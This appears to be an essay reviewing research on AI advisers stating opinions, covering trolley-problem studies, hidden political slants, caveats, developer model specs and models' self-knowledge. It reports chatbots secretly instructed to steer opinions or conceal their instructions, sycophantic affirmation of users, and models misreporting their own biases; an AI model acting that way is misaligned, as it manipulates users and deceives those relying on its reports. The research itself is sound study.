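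A view can also be biased. If the friend raises funds for a living, it would help the woman to know about the job as well as the opinion. But if the friend has no such interest, she has no definite bias to correct for.

*Paternalistic persuasion* draws a similar distinction in medical ethics between informing patients, which means describing each option's risks and benefits as neutrally as possible, and recommending, which adds the doctor's opinion about what the patient should choose. In one example, a pregnant woman has had growths removed from her womb, which makes a dangerous rupture during labour more likely. The doctor recommends a caesarean but will try to arrange the birth she wants if she decides against it. She still makes the decision, and she knows more than she would if the doctor had withheld the recommendation.

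Some influence also comes from giving people information. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how people judge AI answers to political questions, points out that an AI that never changed anyone's political opinions would have to hide the facts most likely to change them.

### When it is reasonable to follow a view

How far someone should move towards an adviser's view depends on how reliable each of them is. Suppose there is a right share of income to give away. The woman's own guess has an error with variance A, the AI's figure has an independent error with variance B, and neither has a known bias. The most accurate weighted average gives the AI's figure a weight of A/(A + B). If she starts at 4% and the AI suggests 10%, she should settle on 7% if they are equally reliable, and on 5.2% if the variance of the AI's error is four times hers.

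A caveat can improve this calculation by correcting her estimate of B. Learning that the AI is only giving an opinion should make her shift her view less if she had taken it for an authority, and should change nothing if she already knew. Nobody can measure A or B for a moral question, because there are no agreed answers to score people against. Someone who doubts that moral questions have right answers will also doubt that A and B exist.

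Researchers can still test whether people are deferring for good reasons by changing something that ought to affect how much the advice is worth and seeing whether people follow it less. For example, they can remove the reasons, attribute the advice to a less qualified source, or use an adviser whose answer to the same question varies at random. If people's views shift just as far, they are not responding to the quality of the advice, and the steering is more than reasonable deference would explain. It is also a bad sign if people don't notice the shift, because they are then unlikely to reconsider.

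This test works better for groups than for individuals. A patient who follows an unexplained recommendation may have an excellent reason to trust her doctor. An advisee who sees only one answer also can't know that the adviser would have given someone else the opposite one.

### Moral advice from ChatGPT

The test requires an adviser that gives inconsistent advice, as the early ChatGPT did. In December 2022, two weeks after its release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023) asked it in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

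They then recruited 1,851 Americans, who each read one of these answers before judging a version of the trolley problem. In both versions, a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot", and others that it came from a moral adviser.

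The advice influenced judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority judgement. Among people who thought the advice came from a moral adviser, 72% approved of pushing the stranger after advice in favour, and 17% after advice against. Among those who knew it came from ChatGPT, the figures were 63% and 25%.

Krügel and colleagues conclude that the effect was almost the same whether or not people knew the source. That is true of the switch version, but in the bridge version people's answers differed by 55 percentage points between the two kinds of advice when the source was called a moral adviser, and by 38 points when it was named as ChatGPT. The difference between those gaps just missed significance (p = 0.054). Naming the chatbot may have removed up to a third of the advice's influence in the bridge version, though the comparison was with a source whose title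 suggests authority.

The participants underestimated how much the advice had affected them. When asked, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it. Yet the judgements participants thought they would have made also depended on which advice they had read. Only 67% thought other participants would have judged the same without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

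*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) repeated the bridge experiment with 1,269 people to find out whether people were responding to the chatbot's arguments. Half the versions of the advice included a few sentences of argument, and the other half contained only the one-sentence recommendation.

| Stated source | Argument included | Approved of pushing, after advice for | Approved of pushing, after advice against | Gap in points |
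|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |

The arguments did not make the advice more influential, although people found it more plausible with them (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6, when the source was ChatGPT). Krügel and colleagues think that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of it, and look for a justification afterwards. Their evidence is that people who followed ChatGPT rated its advice as more plausible than people who followed the moral adviser rated the same words. A simpler explanation is that people who thought little of ChatGPT's moral authority may have followed it only if they found the advice itself convincing, which would raise the average rating among its followers.

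People followed whichever answer they read, and followed it just as far when it gave no reasons, so by the test above most of this influence was not reasonable deference. If removing the whole argument made so little difference, adding a caveat about the adviser's limits may not make much either.

The result may not extend to every moral question, however. The arguments were short and, by the researchers' own account, not deep, and many people could have thought of them unaided. The trolley problem is a hypothetical choice between two bad outcomes, and people lose nothing by changing their minds about it. Both experiments counted only participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, and in the first experiment only 41% could. Because everyone received advice, we can't tell how much either answer changed what people thought.

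Later work has found similar influence, with some limits. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants in total. ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's, but it had less effect on decisions rooted in negative emotions. People who were more afraid of making mistakes were easier to influence, while trust in AI made no difference. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after reading an AI's counterargument. That study didn't compare AI counterarguments with ones from people, so it doesn't show that AI is more persuasive than people are.

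### Models with a moral theory

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether longer conversations could change people's moral outlook, which a single answer about a tram may not do. They instructed one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to reason as a deontologist, for whom some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and another to reason as a utilitarian, for whom the right act is the one with the best overall results. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed all 20 with one of the two models, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again.

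The researchers used a method called process dissociation to measure utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act produces a greater good, so the two theories conflict. In the other half, the harm isn't worth it, so both theories reject the act. A person's utilitarian score, U, is the share of acts she rejects in the second group minus the share she rejects in the first. Her deontological score is the share she rejects in the first group divided by 1 − U. Someone who rejects nine of ten acts in the second group and five of ten in the first scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for utilitarianism and 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, for deontology. The deontological score is undefined (zero divided by zero) for anyone who always follows the consequences, so the researchers had to exclude the few people who did.

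Each model strengthened the inclination it argued from and left the other roughly unchanged. The two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination straight after the conversations, and by 0.53 and 0.73 two weeks later. About two-fifths of the deontological difference and a quarter of the utilitarian one had disappeared, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. The remaining effect is still substantial for one session, which is evidence against the idea that people were only being polite to the chatbot.

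A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group who judged the dilemmas without any AI. Afterwards everyone rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not discussed, including mandatory vaccination, restrictions on guns and legal euthanasia. The deontological model raised people's deontological inclination, and people with a stronger inclination were less willing to support new policies. The utilitarian model had no such indirect effect. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about the dilemmas because it relies on a statistical estimate of how much of the effect on policies passed through the measured inclination. People with strong deontological inclinations may differ from others in ways that also affect their politics.

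No model in either experiment declared its moral theory or described it as one of several. The experiments therefore show how far an undeclared moral view can steer people, but not how much declaring it would help.

### When the AI adapts to the user

An AI can also state a view more often than a person would without detectably affecting what people do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave participants a chance to win £97 in a real lottery and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including those who advised others.

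The AI advisers shared their own preferences more often than the human ones and suggested an amount in 64% of conversations, compared with 33% for the human advisers. Participants found the AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from the AI lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1, so a moderate effect is still possible.

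The AI's flexibility probably explains much of this result. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It never openly challenged what the user was doing, and it explicitly or implicitly affirmed it in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

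The calculation above assumed that the adviser's error was independent of the advisee's. If the AI has adjusted its figure to suit the woman asking about charity, the figure partly repeats her own guess and should count for less than a friend's independent opinion. Calling it "my view" would then be misleading, however modest the caveat sounds.

### The missing experiment

In most of the experiments on labels and warnings, the notice came from the researchers, as a banner or card, rather than from the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed their flattering chatbot not to disclose its instructions, so the banner warned people about behaviour that the chatbot never acknowledged. A caveat in the AI's own answer arrives with the opinion and in the same voice, so people may be less likely to overlook it. But they may also take it as a sign of good character, as the woman in the charity example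 might.

A caveat can also mean several things. "This is my view" identifies whose opinion it is, "I may be wrong" expresses uncertainty, and "thoughtful people disagree" gives the advisee some information about what others believe. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested something close to the second. Their 304 American participants rated factual claims and matters of opinion from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI's response. The responses varied in how detailed they were and whether they sounded unsure, moderately confident or certain.

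Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also moved people along the scale but were less likely to make them switch sides. When the AI sounded unsure, people were more likely to move away from its position, often because they had misread which side it was on. If moral opinions work the same way, a strong caveat would weaken the AI's influence, but a light one might make its opinion more persuasive than a flat assertion.

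Wu and colleagues also cite research in which people who read phrases like "I'm not sure" were more likely to check the answers and relied less on wrong ones. Checking helps with a question such as where the 2016 Olympics took place, but the woman can't look up how much she owes to strangers.

The closest comparison of an opinion with a neutral answer is in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. One version gave an argument on each side, one always agreed with the student, and one always disagreed, in the first person ("I understand, but I disagree, because..."). Afterward, 31% of students had changed their stance with the balanced chatbot, 33% with the agreeable one and 59% with the opposing one,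 which they also trusted least. Since a third of students changed their stance even when the chatbot agreed with them, much of the change was probably ordinary wavering. Still, the opposing chatbot moved more people than the balanced one, even though it spoke in the first person. No version added that its opinion was only one among many.

A proper test would compare people who read the same opinion with or without a caveat, people who read a neutral answer, and people who received no answer. It would also need versions that argue for the opposite opinion, to check whether people simply follow whatever they read. Each group would need about 1,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a caveat that cut the shift in people's views by a quarter, assuming that the opinion alone moves them by 10 points on a 100-point scale and that their changes of view have a standard deviation of 20 points.

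Krügel and colleagues suggested in 2023 that chatbots should decline to take moral stances and ideally offer arguments on both sides "along with a caveat". They did not test the caveat. They also warned that a chatbot may not recognise a moral question in ordinary life, in which case it would offer a view without the caveat.

### Doctors who state a preference

Doctors have long had to decide whether to tell patients what they would choose. One American doctor quoted in *‘An Unimaginable Challenge’*, a study of decisions about ventilation for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, usually gives an opinion but tells patients that it is personal. The doctor thinks it is unfair to withhold guidance from patients when doctors have seen the disease before and understand it much better.

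*Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally* (Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues, 2021) is the closest human equivalent of the missing experiment. The researchers showed 684 people in the Netherlands, nearly half of them patients, a video of a doctor describing two treatments for a rheumatic disease, cancer or kidney disease. In half the videos, the doctor mentioned his very good experiences with one of the treatments. In half, he stressed the importance of discussing "what is important to you and what feels best for you". Viewers heard both statements, either one alone, or neither.

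Viewers then rated their own preference from 0, for the treatment the doctor favoured, to 10, for the other. The average was 5.3 when he had not expressed a preference and 4.7 when he had. Reminding people that their own priorities mattered made them feel slightly more involved in the decision, but it did not significantly reduce the influence of the doctor's preference. That influence was small, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction. The reminder also differed from an AI's usual caveat, since it stressed the patient's values and did not question the doctor's opinion.

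Most participants (88%) said the doctor's preference would influence them at least to some extent, and 81% said they would welcome this. But how much influence a person expected had no significant effect on which treatment she preferred. Like the people advised by ChatGPT, these participants seem to have been poor judges of how easily others could sway them.

*The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* (Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues, 2020) also found that a doctor's recommendation sways people who have been told that their own preferences should count. The 201 participants, nearly all students, imagined having torn a knee ligament and learned that surgery and physiotherapy work equally well. They still moved towards whichever treatment a doctor in a video recommended. Because every participant was reminded that their preferences should count, the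 experiment can't show whether the reminder reduced the shift.

Giving people independent information first may do more than adding a caveat. *Can facts trump unconditional trust?*, a study of a national sample of German adults, found that evidence-based information about cancer screening before a consultation more than halved the influence of a doctor's poorly founded recommendation. The information gave people something to compare the recommendation with, which a caveat does not. Moral questions have no equivalent of a screening trial, but someone who has already read a good argument on each side is in a somewhat similar position to the people who received the screening information.

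### Teachers who share their politics

Teachers face the same choice with advisees who are younger and can't easily leave. *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?* (McAvoy, 2017) distinguishes sharing a view, or presenting it as one of many possible views, from advocating it, or trying to persuade students to adopt it. Teachers can also impose a view without meaning to. In one of McAvoy's examples, an economics teacher says in a lecture that the economy has improved under President Obama and that anyone who disagrees doesn't know what they are talking about. Students may take this as fact because nothing marks it as an opinion.

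An AI that gives five arguments for one side is closer to advocating a view than sharing it, even if it adds "this is only my view." The difference is hard to see in classrooms too. In research by McAvoy and Diana Hess, students in the same class often disagreed about whether their teacher had shared views at all.

Of the 518 students Hess and McAvoy surveyed, 79% thought it was fine for social studies teachers to give their opinions in class, though the students interviewed objected to preaching. About half of the 35 teachers surveyed worried that students would simply adopt their view. McAvoy thinks this is less likely when students have spent weeks weighing arguments and evidence, and the German screening study gives that idea some indirect support.

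None of this measures whether students' opinions changed. Nor do experiments by Liebertz and Giersch at two American universities, which found that professors who voiced political opinions were no less appealing to students, and more appealing to some. The research on warning labels shows that people's opinion of an adviser is a poor guide to how much the adviser has influenced them.

### Small shifts in a large population

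Even a notice that worked quite well could leave a large effect if many people consulted the same system. Suppose support for a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, so that half the population is in favour. If everyone then moved up by 12.6 points, the average shift without a notice in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 69% would be in favour. If a notice halved the shift to 6.3 points, 60% would be. To keep the majority below 51%, the notice would have to remove about 95% of the shift.

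The result depends heavily on how opinions are spread. In the last row of the table, half the population clusters around 20 and half around 80, each with a standard deviation of 10.

| Assumed distribution of opinion | In favour after a shift of 12.6 points | In favour after a shift of 6.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 25 | 69% | 60% |
| Normal, standard deviation 15 | 80% | 66% |
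| Two opposed camps | 52% | 50% |

An AI would therefore be most able to change the majority view on questions where people are undecided, but it would have little power to do so where they have already taken sides. Whether everybody shifts by the same amount matters less, because only people who start just below the middle change the majority. They may also be the easiest to move. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, moderates seemed most open to a chatbot's political arguments, while some people with more extreme views became more entrenched.

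These figures also hold only if everyone consults the AI and the shift lasts. If only a quarter of people consulted it, the figures in the first row would fall to about 55% and 52%.

The most important condition for an AI to shift a population's moral opinion is that it gives everyone the same view. The ChatGPT of December 2022, which argued for both sides of the trolley problem, could change many individual judgements while leaving the overall balance of opinion roughly where it was. A model that adapts its opinion to each user may have little effect on individual judgements or the overall balance. Greater consistency would make an AI a more reliable moral adviser for each person, but would also give it more power to move the whole population in one direction.

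## Is an adviser that withholds its view any safer?

If an AI keeps its opinion to itself, the woman who asked about charity never sees the figure of ten per cent. But the AI still chooses which positions to describe, which to put first and what words to use, and a leaning can affect each choice. So a stated view should be compared with the answer she would otherwise have received, which may lean the same way without showing it. In experiments, such answers have influenced people slightly when nobody intended it, and considerably when the AI had hidden instructions to lean.

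### History lessons with no opinion in them

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested unintended bias on 1,912 Americans. Everyone read summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. One group read Wikipedia's text. Another read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked only to write as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberate liberal or conservative slant. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

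Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
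| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The ordinary summaries moved readers about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones, although nobody had asked for a slant. The effect on one reader is small, but it is in the same direction for everyone who asks. If a population's opinions were normally distributed and evenly split, and everyone shifted by 0.14 standard deviations, about 56% would end up on the liberal side.

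The evidence for the ordinary summaries is not strong, however. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect. They also deliberately chose obscure events. In Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Karell says that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have shown no effect, because people already have firm opinions about them. Karell adds that small effects might build up with repeated chatbot use, but nobody has tested this.

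The experiment also cannot show which text was slanted, because it used Wikipedia as the yardstick. An entry that leaned to the right would have produced the same gap as a summary that leaned to the left. However, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to frame many similar events in a liberal way, even with a simpler prompt. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) quotes Karell as saying that Wikipedia is open about how people edit its entries, while the development of chatbots is opaque.

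### Chatbots with a hidden slant

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested a much stronger slant in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. Their 299 American participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, knew they would be talking to an AI, but not that the researchers had told one version of it (GPT-3.5) to lean left and another to lean right. A third version had no slant.

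In one task, people gave their opinions on little-known political topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. One topic was covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, which conservatives tend to support. On topics that conservatives tend to support, the odds that a Democrat would shift further towards support were about 2.7 times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one. On topics that liberals tend to support, the odds of a conservative shift were about four times as high for both parties.

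In the other task, people acted as a city mayor dividing money among four services, and the chatbot commented on their plans. The table shows how much the average share for each service changed, in percentage points, when people talked to a chatbot that leaned against their party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
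| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These figures show the effect of a hidden instruction, which is likely to be larger than that of an ordinary chatbot's leaning. The neutral chatbot is better evidence on whether reticence protects people. It refused to take a stance on 76% of the questions in a standard test of political attitudes, compared with 6% for the conservative chatbot and none for the liberal one. Yet on the liberal topics it moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further.

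This does not prove that the neutral chatbot was biased. One of the liberal topics was the Lacey Act of 1900, an American law against trade in illegally taken wildlife, and people may have good reason to support it once they learn what it does. Because every participant talked to a chatbot, the experiment can't separate the effect of learning the facts from the effect of how the chatbot presented them.

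### How an answer can lean without an opinion

An answer can steer people through the facts and positions it includes or omits, how it frames the question, and what it emphasizes.

Even in a fair-minded survey, an adviser can influence someone by choosing which positions to include. Suppose the AI describes three positions on how much the woman needs to give to charity and endorses none of them. If the positions are nothing, 2% and 10%, the middle one is 2%. If they are 2%, 10% and 50%, the middle one is 10%. People hold all of these positions, so neither list contains anything false, but someone who distrusts extremes would give five times as much after reading the second list as after reading the first. The lawyers in the mock trial had the same kind of power over jurors who picked the bottom of the range.

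Framing determines what kind of question the advisee thinks she is answering. Fisher and colleagues had another model, GPT-4, classify the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations, such as appeals to values or authority. The techniques did not differ significantly among the three chatbots, although the result was close to the threshold (p = 0.07). The chatbots' frames did differ clearly. The conservative chatbot wrote about protecting citizens and supporting veterans, while the liberal one wrote about a more equitable society. A chatbot can lead a mayor to fund the police by getting her to think about danger, or schools by getting her to think about fairness, without making a false claim or a recommendation.

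Emphasis can change how strongly a text supports a position without changing which side it takes. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studies AI tools that rewrite social media posts. The researchers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and kept only rewrites that stayed on the author's side, since few people would publish a post that contradicted them. When Google's Gemma 3 model rewrote posts about feminism, most still moved towards "in favour", so a mild critic sounded milder and a mild supporter sounded keener. Neither would have much reason to object, and their readers would think the opinion was entirely the author's.

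Omission is the hardest to detect because it leaves nothing on the page to question. The bookshop chatbot that concealed its promotions worked partly by adding caveats to other books' descriptions, which a careful shopper could have noticed. But the woman who reads about three positions on charity can't notice that a fourth is missing if she has never heard of it.

### Three policies

An AI that answers contested questions can state its view with a caveat, survey the positions without giving its own, or give its view only when asked.

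The best argument for an adviser stating its view is that the advisee can then see it. She can ask for reasons, look for the other side's reply, and read the rest of the answer knowing which way it probably leans. If the view would have shaped the answer anyway, hiding it leaves the influence in place and takes away her warning. The view may also be worth hearing, as a well-read friend's opinion would be.

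The drawback of stating a view is that the view itself influences the advisee. Suppose the slant in a neutral-looking answer would move her by h, hearing the view would move her by a further s, and disclosure removes a share r of the total. She moves by h if the adviser withholds its view and by (1 − r)(h + s) if it states it. Stating the view therefore moves her less only if r is greater than s/(h + s).

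The 0.10 shift in the Yale experiment equals 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If stating the view added 7.5 points, for a total close to the effect of Gallegos and colleagues' short policy messages, disclosure would have to remove more than 75% of the influence to protect the advisee better than silence does. The most explicit notice about an AI's aims removed about half, and a modest caveat on a moral opinion would probably remove less. Silence therefore steers people less when the slant is slight. If the hidden slant were worth 8 points and the stated view added only 2, disclosure would need to remove more than 20%. The case for stating views is therefore strongest when the hidden slant is large, but an AI with a large hidden slant is also the least likely to be candid about it.

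(The calculation counts all movement as bad, although some of it may come from good reasons.)

Surveying the positions adds the least pressure and gives the advisee material to reason with. Students in Song and colleagues' study changed their stance about half as often with a balanced chatbot as with one that argued against them. This approach also suits an adviser with millions of advisees, because it doesn't give them all the same answer. Its main weakness is that it can look more neutral than it is. It can also produce false balance, when an AI gives equal space to two positions though one has much better support. And it leaves a sincere question unanswered when someone wants to know what the AI would conclude.

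Giving an opinion only when asked deals with that last problem and leaves the choice to the advisee. Someone who asks "what do you think?" knows that the reply is an opinion. How often people ask depends on the task. Only about 6% of Fisher and colleagues' participants asked the chatbot for its opinion when learning about a topic, compared with 48% when drawing up a budget. In the learning task, four-fifths of the first questions were about what the topic was. So under this policy an AI would often give opinions on practical decisions, but most people looking up information would see only the neutral-looking answer, with whatever slant it had.

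### What the developers' rules ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen something close to the last two policies. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side of deep disagreements. It asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral wording, and generally not volunteer its opinions on divisive issues. If someone asks directly, Claude may decline to give its view while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

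An adviser that acknowledges having a view without stating it discloses little. The woman would learn that Claude has a view on charity but not what it is, much like a client of the brokerage that told clients its staff may buy or sell the shares it discusses. General notices of this sort have done little to reduce an AI's influence on opinions. The acknowledgement matters more for honesty, since an AI that claimed to have no view would be misleading her.

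OpenAI's rules have changed more. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the first Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". That rule is hard to apply, because accurate information changes minds too. By the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company was instead telling models not to pursue an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints or refusing to engage with controversial topics. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* identified the rule against refusing to engage as a major shift, because it treats silence as a way of taking sides. On moral questions, models were generally supposed to give context and a range of perspectives without taking a stance, except on clear wrongs such as slavery.

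On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces them as guidance for cases that instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers may request an answer from one side's point of view, but the model must not treat its guess about what would please them as such a request.

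That exception is easier to defend than a general permission to give opinions. A student who asks for the case against capital punishment has chosen the slant herself, so she already knows what a disclosure would tell her. The ban on inferring her preference also helps prevent flattery, in which the AI repeats her opinion as if it were its own.

The new Spec also covers a subtler kind of steering, in which a model acts on its own idea of what someone really wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that allows the model to raise consequences a person may have overlooked but warns it against acting on a guess about what they will eventually choose. An AI that expected the woman to become more generous on reflection could mention what her money might do, but should not plan her budget as if she had already agreed. Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to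 the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had already explained why the company does not want models to act on their own view of what is good for society.

Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The Yale summaries may be an example of this gap between rules and behaviour, because they came from an OpenAI model and the company had asked its models to assume an objective point of view since 2024. Rules against having an agenda are also better suited to preventing deliberate steering than to preventing a slant picked up in training, which a model may follow while trying to be fair.

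### Whether people are owed the disclosure anyway

One argument for disclosure doesn't depend on whether it protects anyone. Someone who relies on an adviser is deciding whom to trust, and she can't do that properly if the adviser withholds something relevant. On this argument, a surgeon who earns a fee for an operation should tell the patient even if she would have had the operation anyway, because hiding the fee treats her as someone to manage. People do seem to mind concealment. McCartney and colleagues' participants trusted doctors least when they discovered an interest the doctor had hidden, and the people who learned about the persuasive chatbot's instructions wanted tougher penalties for the campaign behind it.

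The dice experiment is a hard case for this argument. If people are owed such information whatever the consequences, the adviser had to disclose his conflict even though doing so led more advisees to take the worse lottery. But the argument requires only that advisees know about the conflict, and the knowledge did less harm when it came from someone other than the adviser. The argument can therefore still hold, but it requires care about who makes the disclosure and how.

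The case for disclosure is also stronger for interests than for views. A judge must disclose a financial stake in a case but need not say how she votes in elections, and few litigants think her silence wrongs them. By that standard, people have a clearer right to know that a company has paid for an AI to recommend its products, or that an AI has instructions to change their minds, than to know the AI's opinion about charity.

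The comparison has limits, though. A judge gives written reasons, higher courts can overturn her, and other judges with different politics hear other cases. An AI that millions of people consult is not balanced by others in this way, so the public has a better claim to know which way it leans. Its developer could publish measurements of the model's leanings without adding an opinion to every answer. But publication alone would probably reach few people, since participants in McCartney and colleagues' study rarely found all of a doctor's declared interests.

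The argument also sets a minimum standard for what a disclosure contains. Most people already know that AI can be biased, so disclosing only that gives them little of what they are owed. Confidently stating that a model leans left is worse if its developers don't know whether it does. Nobody can owe disclosure of a slant they are unaware of, and a model may lack information about its own.

The main reply to the argument is that an ineffective disclosure is worse than none, because it makes people feel safe and shifts responsibility on to them. The claim about safety is partly right, since disclosure did increase people's trust in the bloggers and surgeons. But warnings about AI have mostly lowered trust or left it unchanged, and no warning described so far has clearly increased an AI's influence.

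It is more plausible that people feel falsely secure once they have spotted an adviser's bias. About 54% of the people who talked to Fisher and colleagues' slanted chatbots recognised the bias, and they were swayed about as much as those who did not. They may have thought that spotting the bias was enough to protect them. Fisher and colleagues caution that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference. They also asked about bias only after the conversations, so people who noticed it may have differed from the others in other ways.

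But the same result is evidence against withholding a view. The other 46% thought the chatbot was probably or definitely not biased. They had seen no notice, only answers that looked neutral, and their confidence was as misplaced as any that a weak caveat could produce. The false-security objection therefore also applies to an adviser that withholds its view and presents its answer as balanced, and may apply more strongly to it than to one that admits a leaning.

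The claim that disclosure shifts responsibility away from the adviser is harder to answer. People judged it less unethical to mislead someone after a disclosure, and a company that has displayed a warning can more easily argue that users should have heeded it. But a disclosure shifts responsibility only if regulators, courts and the public allow it to. In Church and Kuang's experiment, fines protected investors only when combined with disclosure, so the warning there helped investors hold the adviser responsible.

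## Can an AI report its own bias accurately?

Current AI models are poor judges of their own behaviour. Researchers found that models' predictions about themselves were barely related to what they did, and the errors tended to make the models look better than they were. A company can also instruct its chatbot to favour a product and hide that it is doing so. Researchers have barely tested whether models give more slanted advice after disclosing a bias, as the human advisers with coin jars did.

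Suppose the woman who asked about charity also asks the AI whether it is biased on the subject, and it says it isn't, although it leans towards generous giving. The model may have no information about this leaning, which it picked up in training. It may have the information but misreport it, perhaps because training rewarded reassuring answers. Or a fundraising company may have deployed it with instructions to suggest high figures and not to disclose this. The reply is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Training the model to recognise its own leanings would help if it lacked the information, but not if it had been instructed to hide them.

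### What models know about themselves

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour. They used nine existing tests of behaviours such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools, and ran them on twelve models and model variants from six developers. One test measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user objected, in each of many academic subjects. They then asked the model how often it would do this in each subject, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

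| What the prediction was based on | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation, with a question about "you" | 0.04 |
| The model's own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The exact test questions, with a question about "you" | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions, with a question about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
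| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models made better predictions when they saw the exact questions, but not when they were asked about themselves instead of AI agents in general. A separate model also made better predictions from a model's record (0.28) than the model itself did (0.19). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a fairly good theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI, but know little about how individual models differ.

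General knowledge about AI may be enough to help an advisee with a bias that most models share, but it fails for a bias peculiar to one system, such as a slant its company trained into it. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the behaviour in each test was specific to the individual model. The share was about 4% for ordinary knowledge questions and about 97% for tests of whether AI agents follow a company's policies. Demographic bias also had one of the highest shares. General knowledge about AI is therefore least useful for some of the behaviour people would most want a model to disclose.

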